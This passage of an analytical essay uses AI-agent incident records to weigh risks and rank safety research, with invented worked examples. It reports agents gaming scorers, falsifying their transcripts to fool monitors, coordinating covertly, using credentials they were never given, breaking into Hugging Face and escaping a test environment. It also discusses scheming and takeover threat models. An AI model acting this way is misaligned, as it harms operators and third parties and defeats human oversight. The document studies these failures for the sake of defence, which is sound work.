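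The drawback is that someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning. If Lemkin had known that the agent could reach his live data from the development version, he could have asked Replit to separate the two. A practical version would need software that finds such hazards automatically, and agents might respond less to its warnings if many were false.

Wang and colleagues also took 208 harmful sessions and stopped each one just before the harmful step. They let the same model choose the next step again five times, with the context either unchanged or edited in one way. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the rate of harm by half or more, and a neutral note did not. The two most common reasons were that the task had asked for the step (63 sessions) and that the agent had not seen the hazard (53), with some sessions in both groups.

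The first reason partly follows from the design of the rebuilds. An agent doing its task normally has to reach the hazard, so it is unsurprising that many tasks included a request for the harmful step.

In another 42 sessions, the agent kept taking the harmful step even with a warning directly before it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounts for 22 of these and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. These cases need a limit on what the agent can do, because better warnings would help little.

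### Defences outside the model

About half of the rebuilds also ran with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. With a defence in place, the models caused harm in 1% to 7% of sessions.

With checks on the agent's tools, such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions, harm occurred in at most 5% of sessions. When Wang and colleagues kept the harmful action but changed its form, harm occurred in 10% to 43% of sessions. One check stopped agents from fetching pages that a website had listed as off limits to automated visitors. When the researchers moved the data to a page that wasn't on the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it every time.

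Checks worked better when they tested the property relevant to the incident. In one rebuild, an attacker changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it depended on a digital fingerprint of the description, which changes if anyone edits the text.

No model caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, but that user approved only actions requested in the task. Real people get tired and click "yes". Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. However, those totals cover different rebuilds, and the other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without.

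Tracking where data came from also prevented all harm at first. When the researchers adapted the attacks, harm occurred in 2 of 12 sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1 of 12 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The approach looks promising, but twelve sessions per model is a small sample.

### Replaying a recorded run

Researchers who have a recording of a failed run can test the cause of the failure more directly by restarting the same agent from the point where it went wrong.

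Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test reported causes in a simulated retailer's back office. They restore the exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with one that another AI model proposes, and let the agent continue from there five times. From the resulting success rate, they subtract that of a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues. Without this subtraction, the proposed fix would get credit whenever the agent succeeded by luck on a second try. On 62 failures, the actions proposed by the highest-scoring of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points more than the placebo did.

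This method keeps the original agent and state, which Wang and colleagues cannot do. But the failures come from generated tasks, not real use. A successful repair also may not identify the cause, since a later correction can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

Restoring a state exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Runs from the restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%, although the saved data were identical. The copies had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determines when a tool fails. All copies of the same state agreed with one another, so comparing only copies would not have revealed the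 error. The error did not change the final result of any task, but it might have if a real model had been making the decisions.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames an agent's failure on its history to restart the run without the suspected cause and measure how closely the restart matches the original. Outsiders cannot do this for most public incidents because they have no saved state to restart from. Wang and colleagues accept a looser match so they can test incidents known only from public reports.

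*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) instead checks whether a code change would have prevented a recorded failure. It replays some parts of the run from the recording and runs others live with new code. In one of its six examples, a trading tool treats a request for about $1,000 of shares as an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test confirms that a new cap blocks the order. But the model's outputs are simulated, so the test cannot show how often a real model would place such an order.

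Some failures need two causes together. If Replit's agent could delete live data only because the databases were shared and it ignored the freeze, removing either cause would have prevented the harm. Testing each cause separately would then make each appear to explain all of the harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the credit between steps that interact. In a synthetic test with two equally important steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant step about zero. Applying this approach to public incidents would require rebuilding them with every combination of the suspected causes.

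### What a rebuild cannot show

Wang and colleagues put the hazard in front of the agent every time, so their results do not show how often agents meet it in real use. For a planner, the expected number of incidents depends on both:

incidents = sessions × share of sessions with the hazard × probability of harm when the hazard is present

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 sessions gives an agent an unchecked high-impact action and that 40% of those end in harm. A million sessions would produce 400 incidents. If 1 in 100,000 sessions involves a malicious component and 60% of those end in harm, the same million sessions would produce six. The component is more dangerous when present but causes far fewer incidents. These frequencies are invented, and operators would have to supply the real ones.

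A rebuild also cannot establish that the original agent failed for the same reason as the rebuilt one. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors such as training and standing instructions, contextual factors such as the task and tools, and errors in the agent's processing. Wang and colleagues can change the context, but they usually have to substitute a different system because reports seldom name the model. They can show that a shared database is dangerous for several agents, but they cannot rule out that a fault specific to Replit's agent caused the deletion.

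Incidents with many steps are even harder to rebuild. For the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, in which OpenAI's agents began using a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of OpenAI's models and gave half of the 70 agents a task they could not finish without a missing key. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help. When it listed a read-only site instead, none of 70 agents posted.

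They could not rebuild the escape that followed, because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems. The rate for the first step therefore does not show how likely the whole break-in was. If an attack takes four independent steps and agents take each one half of the time, the full sequence would occur in about 6% of runs. But agents that have already taken one unauthorised step may be more likely to take the next, which would make the true figure higher.

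## Weighing severe or adaptive threats that the record does not show

Even a perfect catalogue of agent incidents, with every session counted and every cause tested, would contain only failures that have already happened. A planner who relied on it could still misjudge the risks from disasters too rare to have occurred yet, attackers who change their methods, and new models with capabilities that older ones lacked.

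### A few events can dominate the losses

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and wiped their data. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. That is about 300 times the ransomware losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025, although the FBI considers its figure artificially low.

Losses are heavy-tailed if the largest ones are rare but still account for much of the total. Data breaches fit this description. Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010) found that, for large V, the chance of a breach exposing more than V people's records is roughly proportional to V^−0.7. A breach ten times as large is therefore only about five times as rare, because 10^0.7 is about 5. Each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as many exposed records to the total as the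 step before it.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, fitted a different curve to ten years of US breaches. Their curve also has a heavy tail, but it eventually drops faster and so predicts fewer enormous breaches. Too few very large breaches are on record to tell the two curves apart with confidence, and those breaches matter most for a forecast. Both studies also measure a breach by the number of records exposed, which is only loosely related to the money lost.

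Reported losses involving AI agents and tools already vary widely. Besides the unauthorised $31.43 purchase, the AI Incident Database lists a reported $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about 200 million times as much. The hackers reportedly used an internal AI tool, though the tool did not necessarily cause the whole loss. Adding this case to 1,000 incidents that cost $10,000 each would raise the average loss from $10,000 to over $6 million.

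A short record usually understates losses from rare disasters and occasionally overstates them. Suppose a $10 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, so it costs $100 million a year on average. A ten-year record has about a 90% chance of containing no such disaster, and a planner who relied on it would estimate the cost at zero. If the record contained one, the estimate would be $1 billion a year, ten times too high.

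### What a clean record rules out

If people have used an agent a million times without a disaster, the chance of a disaster may be zero or merely small. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to find the highest chance that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. If each use has a chance p of disaster, the probability of n uses in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives:

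(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After a million clean uses, one can be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below about 3 in a million per use. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected loss could still be as high as $30,000 per use. Lowering that limit to one dollar would take 30 billion uses without a disaster. The same million uses are much more reassuring when the possible harm is small. If the worst outcome is $1,000 of lost work, the expected loss is at most 0.3 cents per use.

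Small experiments rule out much less. Wang and colleagues calculate that if none of 15 sessions with a rebuilt incident ends in harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 20%. After 30 harmless sessions, it could still be 11%. Their formula is slightly more cautious than the rule of three.

The rule assumes that all uses are independent and equally risky, and that somebody would notice a disaster. Independence is doubtful for AI agents, because thousands of them may run on the same model. An unusual instruction that makes one copy fail may make every copy fail, so a million sessions without that instruction would provide little evidence about its effect.

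The $30,000 figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, so it is a weak argument for a research project. After a million clean uses of a program that sorts holiday photos on a computer with no internet connection, the rule would also give an upper limit of $30,000 per use on the expected loss from a $10 billion disaster, although nobody can say how the program would cause one. Someone who imagined a $10 trillion disaster could raise the limit to $30 million without learning anything new about the program. If people could choose any severity they liked, they could rank any worry above any harm on record.

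If incident records show no cases of a severe threat, the reason to take it seriously has to come from other evidence, such as a demonstrated attack, a known weakness in the system, or a smaller failure that progressed partway toward the severe outcome.

### Attackers follow the money

Attackers change their behaviour when someone builds a defence, unlike a badly configured database. Suppose one attempted attack in 1,000 succeeds and earns $5,000, so an attempt earns $5 on average. If each attempt takes $20 of a criminal's time, few people will bother and the incident catalogues will stay almost empty. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $1, the attack becomes profitable, and the catalogues could go from almost no cases to thousands even though the targets are no weaker.

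Something like this seems to have happened in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks after September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has published a confirmed share.

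The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Older records would therefore have been a good guide to the methods attackers used that autumn, but not to how often they used them. A planner can reasonably rely on a list of attack methods for longer than on a count of attacks.

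Defences also change the record, sometimes by moving attackers to other routes. If a defence blocks a route that costs victims $10 million a year, and half of the attackers switch to an equally profitable one, the defence saves only about $5 million a year.

Defenders adapt as well. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who are sceptical of forecasts of AI catastrophe, give examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* When worms began to spread through the internet, companies responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Attackers had free access to tools that find flaws automatically, but defenders came to rely on them too. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had a large advantage for a brief period. Early research on AI-assisted attacks could help shorten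 such a period, even if defenders would eventually have caught up without it.

### Rates that go out of date

New abilities can make a past failure rate useless. Bengio and colleagues report that, in the year to February 2026, the programming tasks agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour in some cases. Agents have since taken on much longer work, with more steps and usually more access. An accident rate from ten-minute tasks does little to predict how often an agent will cause accidents when it works unsupervised for a day. Bengio and colleagues also report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test record is now weaker evidence of safety.

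METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, shows how quickly the incident record can change. METR began the list for a risk assessment covering February and March 2026. The list contains 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scored each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five of them the agent's steps could have fooled a user even on closer review.

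No agent in the 44 incidents on METR's list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 some OpenAI agents worked out how to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. A monitor that reads only the transcript would be less reliable against such agents than METR's list suggested.

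METR's list shows which behaviours exist, but not how common they are. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cases of cheating and, after a quick review, picked the most interesting. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and only three from OpenAI, which probably reflects how much each company publishes. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade severity within each broad tier, although seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's report on that model.

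Old failures can disappear too. Wang and colleagues tested a newer Claude model on the same rebuilt incidents, and it caused less harm than the original five models. A planner who relied on last year's rates could put too much effort into mistakes that newer models seldom make.

### Do small failures predict large ones?

If disasters are too rare to count, planners could count minor failures instead. Industrial safety experts have argued for decades about whether this works.

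In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that many safety managers still quote. For every accident that causes a major injury, he wrote, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Managers often took this to mean that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents of any kind.

The safety engineer Fred Manuele and other critics object that nobody can find the records behind the ratio. They also point out that Heinrich applied it to accidents of the same kind, so it does not justify using falls on the stairs to predict explosions. But a 2004 study by Wright and van der Schaaf provides some evidence for Heinrich's view. It found that near misses and injuries on British railways had broadly similar causes. Small failures can therefore be informative about large ones when they share causes, but a fixed ratio of 300 to 29 to 1 has little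 support.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its processes were safe. The US Chemical Safety Board counted eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, which were better warnings than the injury rate.

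The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a more careful method since 1979. Its analysts look for precursors of a reactor accident and estimate how close each one came:

1. They take an event that really happened, such as the failure of a pump.
2. They enter it into a model of that plant, which sets out the other safeguards that would have to fail before the reactor core was damaged.
3. They calculate the chance that those remaining safeguards would have failed.

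An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Precursors help only if someone acts on them. In 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem within about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to send operators new instructions, but the company had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators there made a similar mistake, but their reactor had been running at nearly full power, and part of the core melted.

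The nuclear method could be adapted for AI agents. Suppose an agent finds a password that nobody gave it and uses it to enter another company's system. For this to become a major theft, the operator's monitor might have to miss the intrusion (1 in 5), the other company fail to block it (1 in 10), and nobody be able to step in before the data left (1 in 10). Multiplying these invented figures gives a 1 in 500 chance of a major theft.

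Real figures would be much harder to obtain, because nobody has modeled an AI company's safeguards in as much detail as a nuclear plant's. The safeguards may also fail together. For example, an agent that can falsify its own transcript could defeat both the automatic monitor and the people who read the transcript afterwards. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities would then understate the danger.

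Some of the early steps are easy to study, though. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident in which an OpenAI agent entered a restricted part of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. In their version, a browser held a saved sign-in that the agents could use. Five models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. Using whatever access an agent finds is a plausible precursor to a more serious intrusion, and researchers can measure how often agents do this without waiting for a disaster.

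### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face.

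Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. In their report, Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. During the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly took part.

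The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they mistakenly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained a falsified command, always in small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans rather than the scorer.

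The agents' sessions were far from independent because so many agents were copying one another. The rule of three treats each agent as a separate trial, so thousands of earlier sessions without a break-in would have seemed to rule out a break-in involving 700 agents.

The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

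#### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier events. In May, agents used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to communicate in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised the same store and caused an outage. They later used another flaw in it to escape their test environment. The two earlier events were precursors in the nuclear regulator's sense, since they involved the same system and part of the same route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The Financial Times, cited in The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, reported that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

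The warnings look clearer now than they probably did at the time. Researchers would need OpenAI's full list of such warnings, including false alarms, to judge how well they predict trouble. But agents that are supposed to be isolated should not be exchanging messages, so those messages deserved an investigation however likely they were to lead to an attack.

#### What earlier threat models had foreseen

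Will Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that researchers had anticipated the break-in. He cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* also warned of rogue swarms of agents. Alexander (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident*, makes a similar claim about *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. *AI 2027* had argued that training models to succeed at tasks would lead them to pursue success in ways their developers did not intend.

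| Expectation before July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Groups of agents can do things that no member could do alone | Investigators think the group reached several results that single agents would not have |
| Training for success leads to unintended ways of succeeding | Agents attacked an outside company to learn how to fool a scorer |
| A model hides its aims during development to pursue a long-term goal | The incident does not appear to be an example |
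| Developers will take basic precautions with their agents | OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs |

The first two forecasts are broad and give no date or scale, so many different events could have confirmed them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things that surprised her during the investigation, including the number of agents, their willingness to help one another and their efforts to alter their transcripts. Earlier threat models described the kind of failure fairly well, but OpenAI could not have used them to identify which system to secure that summer. As with security research, counting only the forecasts that came true would exaggerate how good such forecasts are.

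At least one other developer's agents have behaved in a related way. Will Anderson recounts an August report from the UK AI Security Institute on security tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and copies of it used public websites to coordinate across test runs. This makes it less likely that such coordination is specific to OpenAI's training.

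#### How worrying the break-in was

Safety researchers had worried most about "scheming", in which a model hides its true aims throughout development to pursue a long-term goal. An essay by Redwood researchers, *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, concludes that the break-in looks more like "score-seeking", in which a model tries to get a high score regardless of its instructions or the side effects. The essay considers score-seeking less dangerous because a score-seeking model cares less about getting caught afterwards, and so will probably cause more visible incidents first.

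The Redwood researchers still expect score-seeking to become dangerous in more capable models, because the surest way for those models to get a high score might be to take control from the people who assign it. They also warn that if developers train models against every trick they notice, the tricks that survive may be the ones nobody can detect.

Cotra is more alarmed. She writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. At the end of August, she thought agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside such a company within six months. METR, by contrast, lists an operation able to withstand a serious effort to shut it down as well beyond the abilities agents had shown. "Halfway" is Cotra's judgement of how closely the incident resembles a takeover and can't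 be used as a probability, but her forecast about abilities is specific enough for evaluators to test by the end of February 2027.

### The case against speculative threat models

*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls a risk "speculative" if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further observation could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the real chance was always close to either 0% or 100%, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because everyone agrees that it can happen. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, to be speculative, like the asteroid.

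They then argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on such a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or precise model, and their personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The size of the harm is equally uncertain, and some people give human extinction almost infinite weight. Multiplying the probability by the harm therefore gives a number that mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions. The $30,000 from the rule of three has the same weakness if someone treats it as an estimate.

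They also argue that companies give a system more responsibility only after it has worked reliably in less critical jobs, and that financial controls and safety rules add further protection. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. On this view, dangerous misalignment would appear early, while the damage was still small.

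Precautions can also do harm. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, that might help contain a superintelligent system, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want stronger evidence before governments restrict people to prevent harm that has not occurred. They prefer measures that help whichever forecast is right, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

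The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting aside a whole category of risk as speculative. Kapoor and Narayanan's own example supports that objection, at least for research. Astronomers kept observing the asteroid YR4 while its risk was speculative, because more observations could settle the question. Research on a speculative AI threat can do the same without restricting anyone's freedom, though it takes researchers away from other work. Kapoor and Narayanan support more funding for research on AI risks, but they would direct more of it to questions such as how criminals actually use AI. They also warn that the news filters which cases reach the AI Incident Database, so their scepticism about speculative risk does not lead them to rely on incident counts.

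The 2026 incidents led Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) to change some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, as opposed to widespread use, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This weakens the argument that dangerous systems would fail early tests, because the harm at OpenAI happened during testing.

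Kapoor and Narayanan still read the break-in mainly as a security failure. They argue that known methods for limiting what agents can do would have prevented it, so an extra dollar is better spent on such controls than on changing what models aim for. Wang and colleagues' tests of defences outside the model support this view. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that today's controls will not be enough for more capable agents, and they want research on better controls.

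Other sceptics question whether "rogue AI" is the right description. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, points out that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had not set itself a goal of its own. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that a truly general intelligence would question an order once its consequences became absurd, so a system that carries on has reached the limits of its intelligence. They may be right, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that a company whose data an AI system is stealing will not much care whether the system is sentient.

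The most important remaining disagreement is whether warnings will keep arriving in time. Kapoor and Narayanan think the break-in supports their expectation that bad behaviour becomes public while agents are still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding what they have done. Cotra thinks these agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators, and that there may not be another warning this clear.

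The discovery of the break-in gives some support to each side. People discovered it before the damage was catastrophic. But according to Alexander, Hugging Face reported the attack several days before OpenAI seems to have learned that its own models were responsible, and Will Anderson writes that OpenAI had earlier cleared the agents' first message board without noticing it. AI companies could help settle the question by publishing how long the behaviour in each serious incident lasted before anyone noticed, and whether their own monitors or an outsider found it. If those delays grow longer as agents become more capable, planners should rely less on getting an early warning.

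## Setting research priorities from the combined evidence

Research planners usually have to decide what to do with their next million dollars, not which threat is worst. They can estimate what a project is worth by multiplying three quantities:

value of a project = expected harm × share of the harm that the project would remove × chance that nobody else removes it in time

Expected harm is the average loss per year, including rare disasters weighted by their probability. The share covers every step between the grant and the reduction in harm. If a project has a 20% chance of producing a remedy, the remedy prevents 20% of cases, and half of operators adopt it, the share is 2%. The share should exclude harm that existing safeguards already prevent. Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI point out that adding a second safeguard may bring no benefit if it catches the same harms as the first.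 The last factor allows for remedies that a vendor, a government or another laboratory would have produced without the grant.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula adapts a method that charities and career advisers use to compare global problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, credits the funder Coefficient Giving with creating the method. It splits the good done by an extra dollar into three parts:

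- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase in a field that spends $10 million a year, but only a 0.1% increase in one that spends $1 billion. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so the same sum usually achieves less in the larger field.

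80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones, so defining a problem more narrowly can raise its rank. "Malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Similarly, "coding agents that delete databases" could outrank "unsafe agents".

The method also has trouble with problems that nobody has worked on, because any spending is an infinite percentage increase. It also assumes that solving part of a problem brings a proportional share of the benefit. That is reasonable for accidents, but a defence that blocks half of all prompt injection methods may prevent much less than half of the harm, because attackers can switch to the other half.

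*Evaluation Frameworks* argues that the three factors are only proxies for the effect of extra effort, so adding up a cause's scores on them may not rank causes correctly. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that problems differ less in solvability than people tend to assume. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' scale scores span a factor of 100 million. If solvability varies so little, rankings will mostly depend on how much harm and how much existing effort the planner assumes.

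The formula at the start of this section avoids percentage increases by giving every project the same budget. It still requires guesses, and the last factor is hard to estimate because companies rarely announce what they are working on.

### A procedure

1. Define the problems at a similar breadth and give each candidate project the same budget.
2. Estimate current harm from incidents and exposure, and record where each figure came from.
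3. Separate the harm that operators could already prevent with known measures.
4. Estimate the share that each project would remove and the chance that nobody else would remove it in time.
5. Repeat the calculation for more capable agents and with rare disasters included.
6. Find the inputs that change the ranking, and pay for better information if it could change the decision.
7. Divide the money and write down what would change the division.

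### A worked example with four candidates

Suppose a funder is considering four research projects that cost $1 million each. The inputs below are invented to illustrate the method, and real ones would have to come from operators.

| Candidate | Incidents a year | Average loss | Share the project removes | Chance nobody else does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive mistakes by coding agents | 20,000 | $10,000 | 2% | 20% |
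| Prompt injection | 500 | $40,000 | 3% | 30% |
| Compromised components | 2,000 | $50,000 | 2% | 30% |
| Groups of agents acting against their operators' aims | 2 | $5 million | 5% | 60% |

Destructive mistakes cost $200 million a year in this example. The project would remove 2% of that, or $4 million, but there is only a 20% chance that nobody else would do so in time, so its expected value is $0.8 million a year.

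These field rates describe the present, but a research project's results may not be used for several years. The next table therefore adds guesses about how much ordinary losses will have grown by then, as people use more capable agents and give them more access, and about the yearly chance and cost of a disaster at that point.

| Candidate | Growth in ordinary losses | Severe case | Expected yearly loss from the severe case |
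|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive mistakes | 2 times | 1% chance of $1 billion | $10 million |
| Prompt injection | 10 times | 0.5% chance of $10 billion | $50 million |
| Compromised components | 4 times | 1% chance of $10 billion | $100 million |
| Groups of agents | 5 times | 0.2% chance of $100 billion | $200 million |

Prompt injection grows most because attackers gain more from hijacking an agent that can spend money. Mistakes grow least because newer models may make fewer of them. The severe scenario for compromised components is about the size of the NotPetya attack.

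The results below are in millions of dollars of prevented harm per year, with ranks in brackets.

| Candidate | Field rates alone | With growth | With severe cases | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive mistakes | 0.80 (1st) | 1.60 (3rd) | 0.84 (3rd) | 1.64 (4th) |
| Prompt injection | 0.18 (4th) | 1.80 (2nd) | 0.63 (4th) | 2.25 (3rd) |
| Compromised components | 0.60 (2nd) | 2.40 (1st) | 1.20 (2nd) | 3.00 (2nd) |
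| Groups of agents | 0.30 (3rd) | 1.50 (4th) | 6.30 (1st) | 7.50 (1st) |

Destructive mistakes fall from first place to last when the calculation includes both growth and severe cases. Growth alone moves prompt injection above destructive mistakes but leaves groups of agents last. Groups of agents reach first place only because of the severe case.

Groups of agents could easily lose first place. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 500, they would only tie with compromised components, and at 1 in 100,000 they would come last. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these probabilities. The ranking also assumes that research on groups of agents is unusually productive and that few others will do it. If groups of agents had the same share and chance as destructive mistakes, they would be worth $1.0 million and come last, even with the severe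 case included.

The low rank of destructive mistakes depends heavily on the assumption that vendors will probably fix the problem themselves. Replit announced separate databases within days of its agent deleting data, but other vendors may be slower. If the chance that nobody else acts were 80% instead of 20%, research on destructive mistakes would be worth $6.6 million, including growth and severe cases, and would rank second.

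The project on compromised components ranks first or second in all four calculations. A planner who distrusts all the guesses about the future therefore has a good reason to fund it, even though it is not the top candidate on current field rates.

### When to pay for better information

Health economists use a method called value of information to calculate what it is worth to learn more before deciding. Minelli and Baio (2015) explain in *Value of Information* that analysts first model the costs and benefits of each option and find the best choice on current evidence. They then estimate how often better evidence would change that choice, and how much better the new choice would be.

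Suppose the funder in the example can afford only one project. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the disaster risk from groups of agents is 1 in 500 a year, which would make a project on that risk worth $7.5 million. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, which would make the project worth about $1.5 million. On average the project is worth $2.7 million, so the funder should choose the one on compromised components, which is worth $3.0 million.

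A study that determined the risk exactly would have a 20% chance of making the funder switch and gain $4.5 million a year, so it is worth up to $0.9 million a year. No real study could be that exact, but one that measured how often isolated agents at several companies find ways to communicate might narrow the estimate at modest cost. A more exact count of past prompt injections would be worth nothing for this decision if prompt injection would rank below compromised components even at the highest plausible count.

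Minelli and Baio acknowledge that the method is complex and that modelling choices, including whose costs to count, can influence its results. An AI company that counted only its own losses would ignore most of the losses its agents caused Hugging Face. A public funder would include them and might rank the same projects differently.

### When a harm needs engineering

Minelli and Baio note that doctors may treat similar patients differently because the evidence is uncertain or because some doctors have not adopted what the evidence supports. More research helps in the first case, while the second needs better ways to promote good practice. They also point out that knowing which diseases do the most damage helps identify neglected areas but doesn't show which studies to run.

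The same distinction applies to AI agents. Preventing a harm is an engineering problem if operators could do it with a known measure that is practical for them to use. It is a research problem if operators who follow the best known practice still suffer the harm, or if the practice blocks so much useful work that they will not follow it.

Many destructive mistakes call for engineering fixes. Wang and colleagues advise agent developers to keep production credentials (the passwords and keys for live systems) out of the agent's reach. An agent that has credentials only for a test database cannot delete the live one, even if it misunderstands its task. Operators can also require a person to confirm irreversible actions. In tests with a simulated user, this prevented all harm.

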